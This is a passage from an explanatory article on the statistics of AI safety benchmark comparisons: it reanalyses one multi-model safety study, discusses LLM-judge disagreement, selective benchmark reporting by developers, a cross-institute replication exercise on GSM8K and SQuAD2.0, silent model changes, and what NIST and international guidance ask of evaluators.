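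A simpler check is to treat the 226 remaining prompts as independent. Haiku's lead over Command R is then 33.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 26 to 42. Its lead over second-placed Claude Sonnet 4 is 0.2 points, which is less than the effect of relabeling one response.

Recomputing can also expose mistakes. Contreras reports that privacy and impersonation did not score significantly below unqualified professional advice. The two averages are 24.3% and 53.8%, a gap of 29.5 points, and the published standard deviations imply that a gap of about 16 points would have been significant under Tukey's test.

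### What the judge and the policies decided

A human rater who could not see the judge's labels checked 226 responses and agreed with the judge on 93% of them. That is good overall accuracy, but the sample has only about 11 responses per model, too few to show whether the judge was harder on some models than on others. About 35% of the sampled responses were unsafe, compared with 27% in the full results, and a random sample would rarely differ by that much.

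Another judge might interpret the policies differently. One prompt asked for song lyrics presented as coming from Adele's next album. Nova Premier wrote lyrics and added a note that they were not from the album, and the judge labelled this response safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro presented its lyrics as an alleged leak, and the judge labelled that response unsafe. Contreras accepts that developers may regard impersonating public figures as satire. A judge that applied this view would raise scores in the weakest domain.

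Comparisons between domains are also hard to interpret because each domain has its own prompts. The prompts on sexual content came with extra instructions to make them more challenging, so a low average there may reflect harder prompts. The F of 37.37 shows that the domain averages differ by more than chance would explain, but not that models handle one kind of harm worse than another.

Outsiders can't settle these questions by rescoring, because Contreras published only sample responses and withheld most of the prompts to keep developers from training on them. As a compromise, publishing a table of the 4,520 safe-or-unsafe labels, with a code number for each prompt, would take little effort and allow paired tests without revealing the prompts. Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark releases also include a "pipeline card" for every scored task, identifying the exact data split,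 metric and software version.

| Conclusion | Does it stand? |
|---|---|
| The models differ in safety | Yes, for these prompts and this judge, on stronger evidence than the paper gives |
| No model differs significantly from any other | No; about 30 pairs do |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 is the overall leader | No; the top six are too close to separate |
| Privacy and impersonation is an industry-wide weakness | Only under this policy and on these prompts |

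The comparison still supports the claim that each of the six highest-scoring models gave fewer unsafe responses than each of the three lowest-scoring ones. The claim applies to models from mid-2025, so it is little help to someone choosing a model now.

### Benchmarks that appear once

Contreras published the whole grid, but developers announcing a new model choose which results to show. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collects the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

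These figures show how much freedom developers have in choosing which results to report. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and its developer runs 20 independent benchmarks. There is a 99% probability that at least five will favour the new model by chance, and the developer could announce only those five. The figures do not prove that developers hid bad results, because a benchmark may be new or suit only one product, and the dataset records what developers highlighted rather than everything they ran. It also covers benchmarks in general, not just safety tests.

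A reader can compare the announcement with the developer's previous one and list the benchmarks that were dropped. Some will have been dropped for a good reason, such as every recent model scoring near 100%. If a safety benchmark was dropped without explanation, the reader should ask the developer for the score. Private testing of several model variants, as on Chatbot Arena, is harder to detect because there is no earlier list to compare against.

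### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

Outsiders can repeat a comparison in three ways, each of which tests something different.

- **The same code and prompts.** This shows whether the published materials produce the published numbers, and how much the numbers vary from run to run. Any bug in the code will produce the same error again.
- **The same prompts, with another team's code.** This can expose bugs and settings that the original report left out.
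- **New prompts for the same claim.** This tests whether the result extends beyond the original prompts. It is the closest equivalent of psychology's replication projects, which recruited new participants.

Readers often check whether the second result falls inside the first result's 95% interval. That test is too strict when the second run uses new prompts, because both results contain error. Even if nothing has changed and the two runs are the same size, the second result will fall inside the interval only about 83% of the time. A better test is whether the interval for the difference between the two runs includes zero.

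Government institutes tried the second kind of repetition in late 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results still differed by more than five percentage points.

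The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The logs helped them trace the gap to how their programs extracted answers from the text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

The teams' results also differed on a second test, SQuAD2.0, which measures reading and includes unanswerable questions, but this time because the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The American team, which spent more time improving its prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. Debugging could not remove this gap, because each score was correct for the prompt used. The teams found it more informative to report the spread across prompting strategies. They also discussed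 preregistration and agreeing in advance how to report negative results.

The exercise shows that experienced teams who met every week could get different results from the same benchmark and model. It can't show how large such gaps usually are, because neither test measures safety and the exercise covered only one model. A later joint exercise tested agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and UK AISI says the exercise's primary focus was again the methods rather than the models' scores.

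### When the model has gone or changed

All three kinds of repetition need the original model. Once a developer has withdrawn it, researchers can only rescore saved responses, and the comparison becomes a historical result. A successor sold under the same name needs its own evaluation.

Silent changes are harder to deal with because the rerun appears to work. Contreras recorded the version of every model, but the entry for Grok 3 is "grok-3", with no date, and the provider could change what that name refers to. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that the same model can behave differently when a provider lowers its numerical precision or misconfigures its chat template. It suggests running a small sample first and comparing the score with published ones. A small sample will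 reveal a badly degraded model but not a shift of a few points.

Suppose a rerun finds a harmful-response rate of 30% where the original found 22%, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The model or the judge may have changed, or the rerun may contain a bug. To help separate these explanations, the team can use an open-weight model whose files it has saved as a control, running it through the same pipeline both times. If the control's rate has not changed, the judge and the code are probably not responsible. To account for changes during a single evaluation, the team can alternate between models and repeat a few fixed prompts at the beginning and end.

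### What current rules ask for

Laws and official standards leave most of this to the evaluator. According to *Auditing the Audit* (2026), the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and a Chinese national standard all call for documented evidence, but none requires a particular benchmark. More specific advice comes from voluntary documents.

The most relevant document is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The international network's guidance, completed in July, still cites that draft. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a separate draft about uplift, the extra ability a system gives its users.

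The documents largely agree on quantifying uncertainty. The NIST draft includes a practice on it, and the network asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or similar measures. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They recommend including explicit measures of uncertainty and calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because a benchmark measures resistance to particular prompts and the word "probability" could lead readers to generalise from that to safety as a whole.

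They also suggest multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Readers should redo the arithmetic, because the published table does not match the formula. For Claude 3 Haiku, the formula gives 0.15% for violence and extremism and 0.90% for sexual content, but the table has 1.15% and 0.12%, which puts the two in the wrong order.

Multiple comparisons get much less attention. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, reviews the draft practice by practice and mentions no rule on multiple comparisons. The network's guidance has no such rule either, and excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. The ten recommendations from Yu and colleagues concern which risks a benchmark covers, how it quantifies them and whether it measures what it should. An evaluator could follow all this advice,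 report an interval for every cell, and still headline a difference that stood out by chance among 1,900 comparisons.

The NIST draft discusses sensitivity analyses, which check how results change with choices such as prompt wording. It also encourages evaluators to share results for individual prompts and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts. The network wants a record of which settings evaluators tried, which they discarded and why. It describes preregistration as best practice and suggests considering several judges or scoring guides. Its guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes safeguard tests, so safety evaluators have to adapt it.

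BenchRisk scores the reliability of the benchmarks themselves, using a list of 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 ways to reduce those risks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page lists scores for 26 benchmarks, which range from 0.115 to 0.706 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a median of about 0.36. A low score is a reason for caution, but a high score does not validate a ranking, because the evaluators may still have tested too few prompts or singled out one striking cell in the results table.

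### Whether the demands cost too much

Small evaluators can reasonably complain that these practices take too many resources. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they use five runs per task. For a grid like Contreras's, five runs would mean 25,000 responses instead of 5,000. Human labels, extra judges and fresh prompts would add more work. The network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open which practices they should put first. If the full list became compulsory, only the developers and a few governments might be able to afford an evaluation, and the public would have fewer independent results.

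But some of these demands take much more work than others. Publishing the number of prompts in each cell, the exact model versions and the list of exclusions takes almost no extra work. Intervals, paired tests and corrections are arithmetic on results the team already has. In Contreras's grid, a better test of the same 200 scores would have changed the result from no significant differences to about 30, with no new responses. Saving the responses takes little effort and lets someone else add a second judge later.

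New responses and human labels are expensive, so a team can limit them to the claims that need them. Five runs per prompt are essential for a claim about how consistently a model refuses, but not for a claim about its average refusal rate. A team that can afford only 226 prompts can still report that the top six models beat the bottom three, without saying which model came first.
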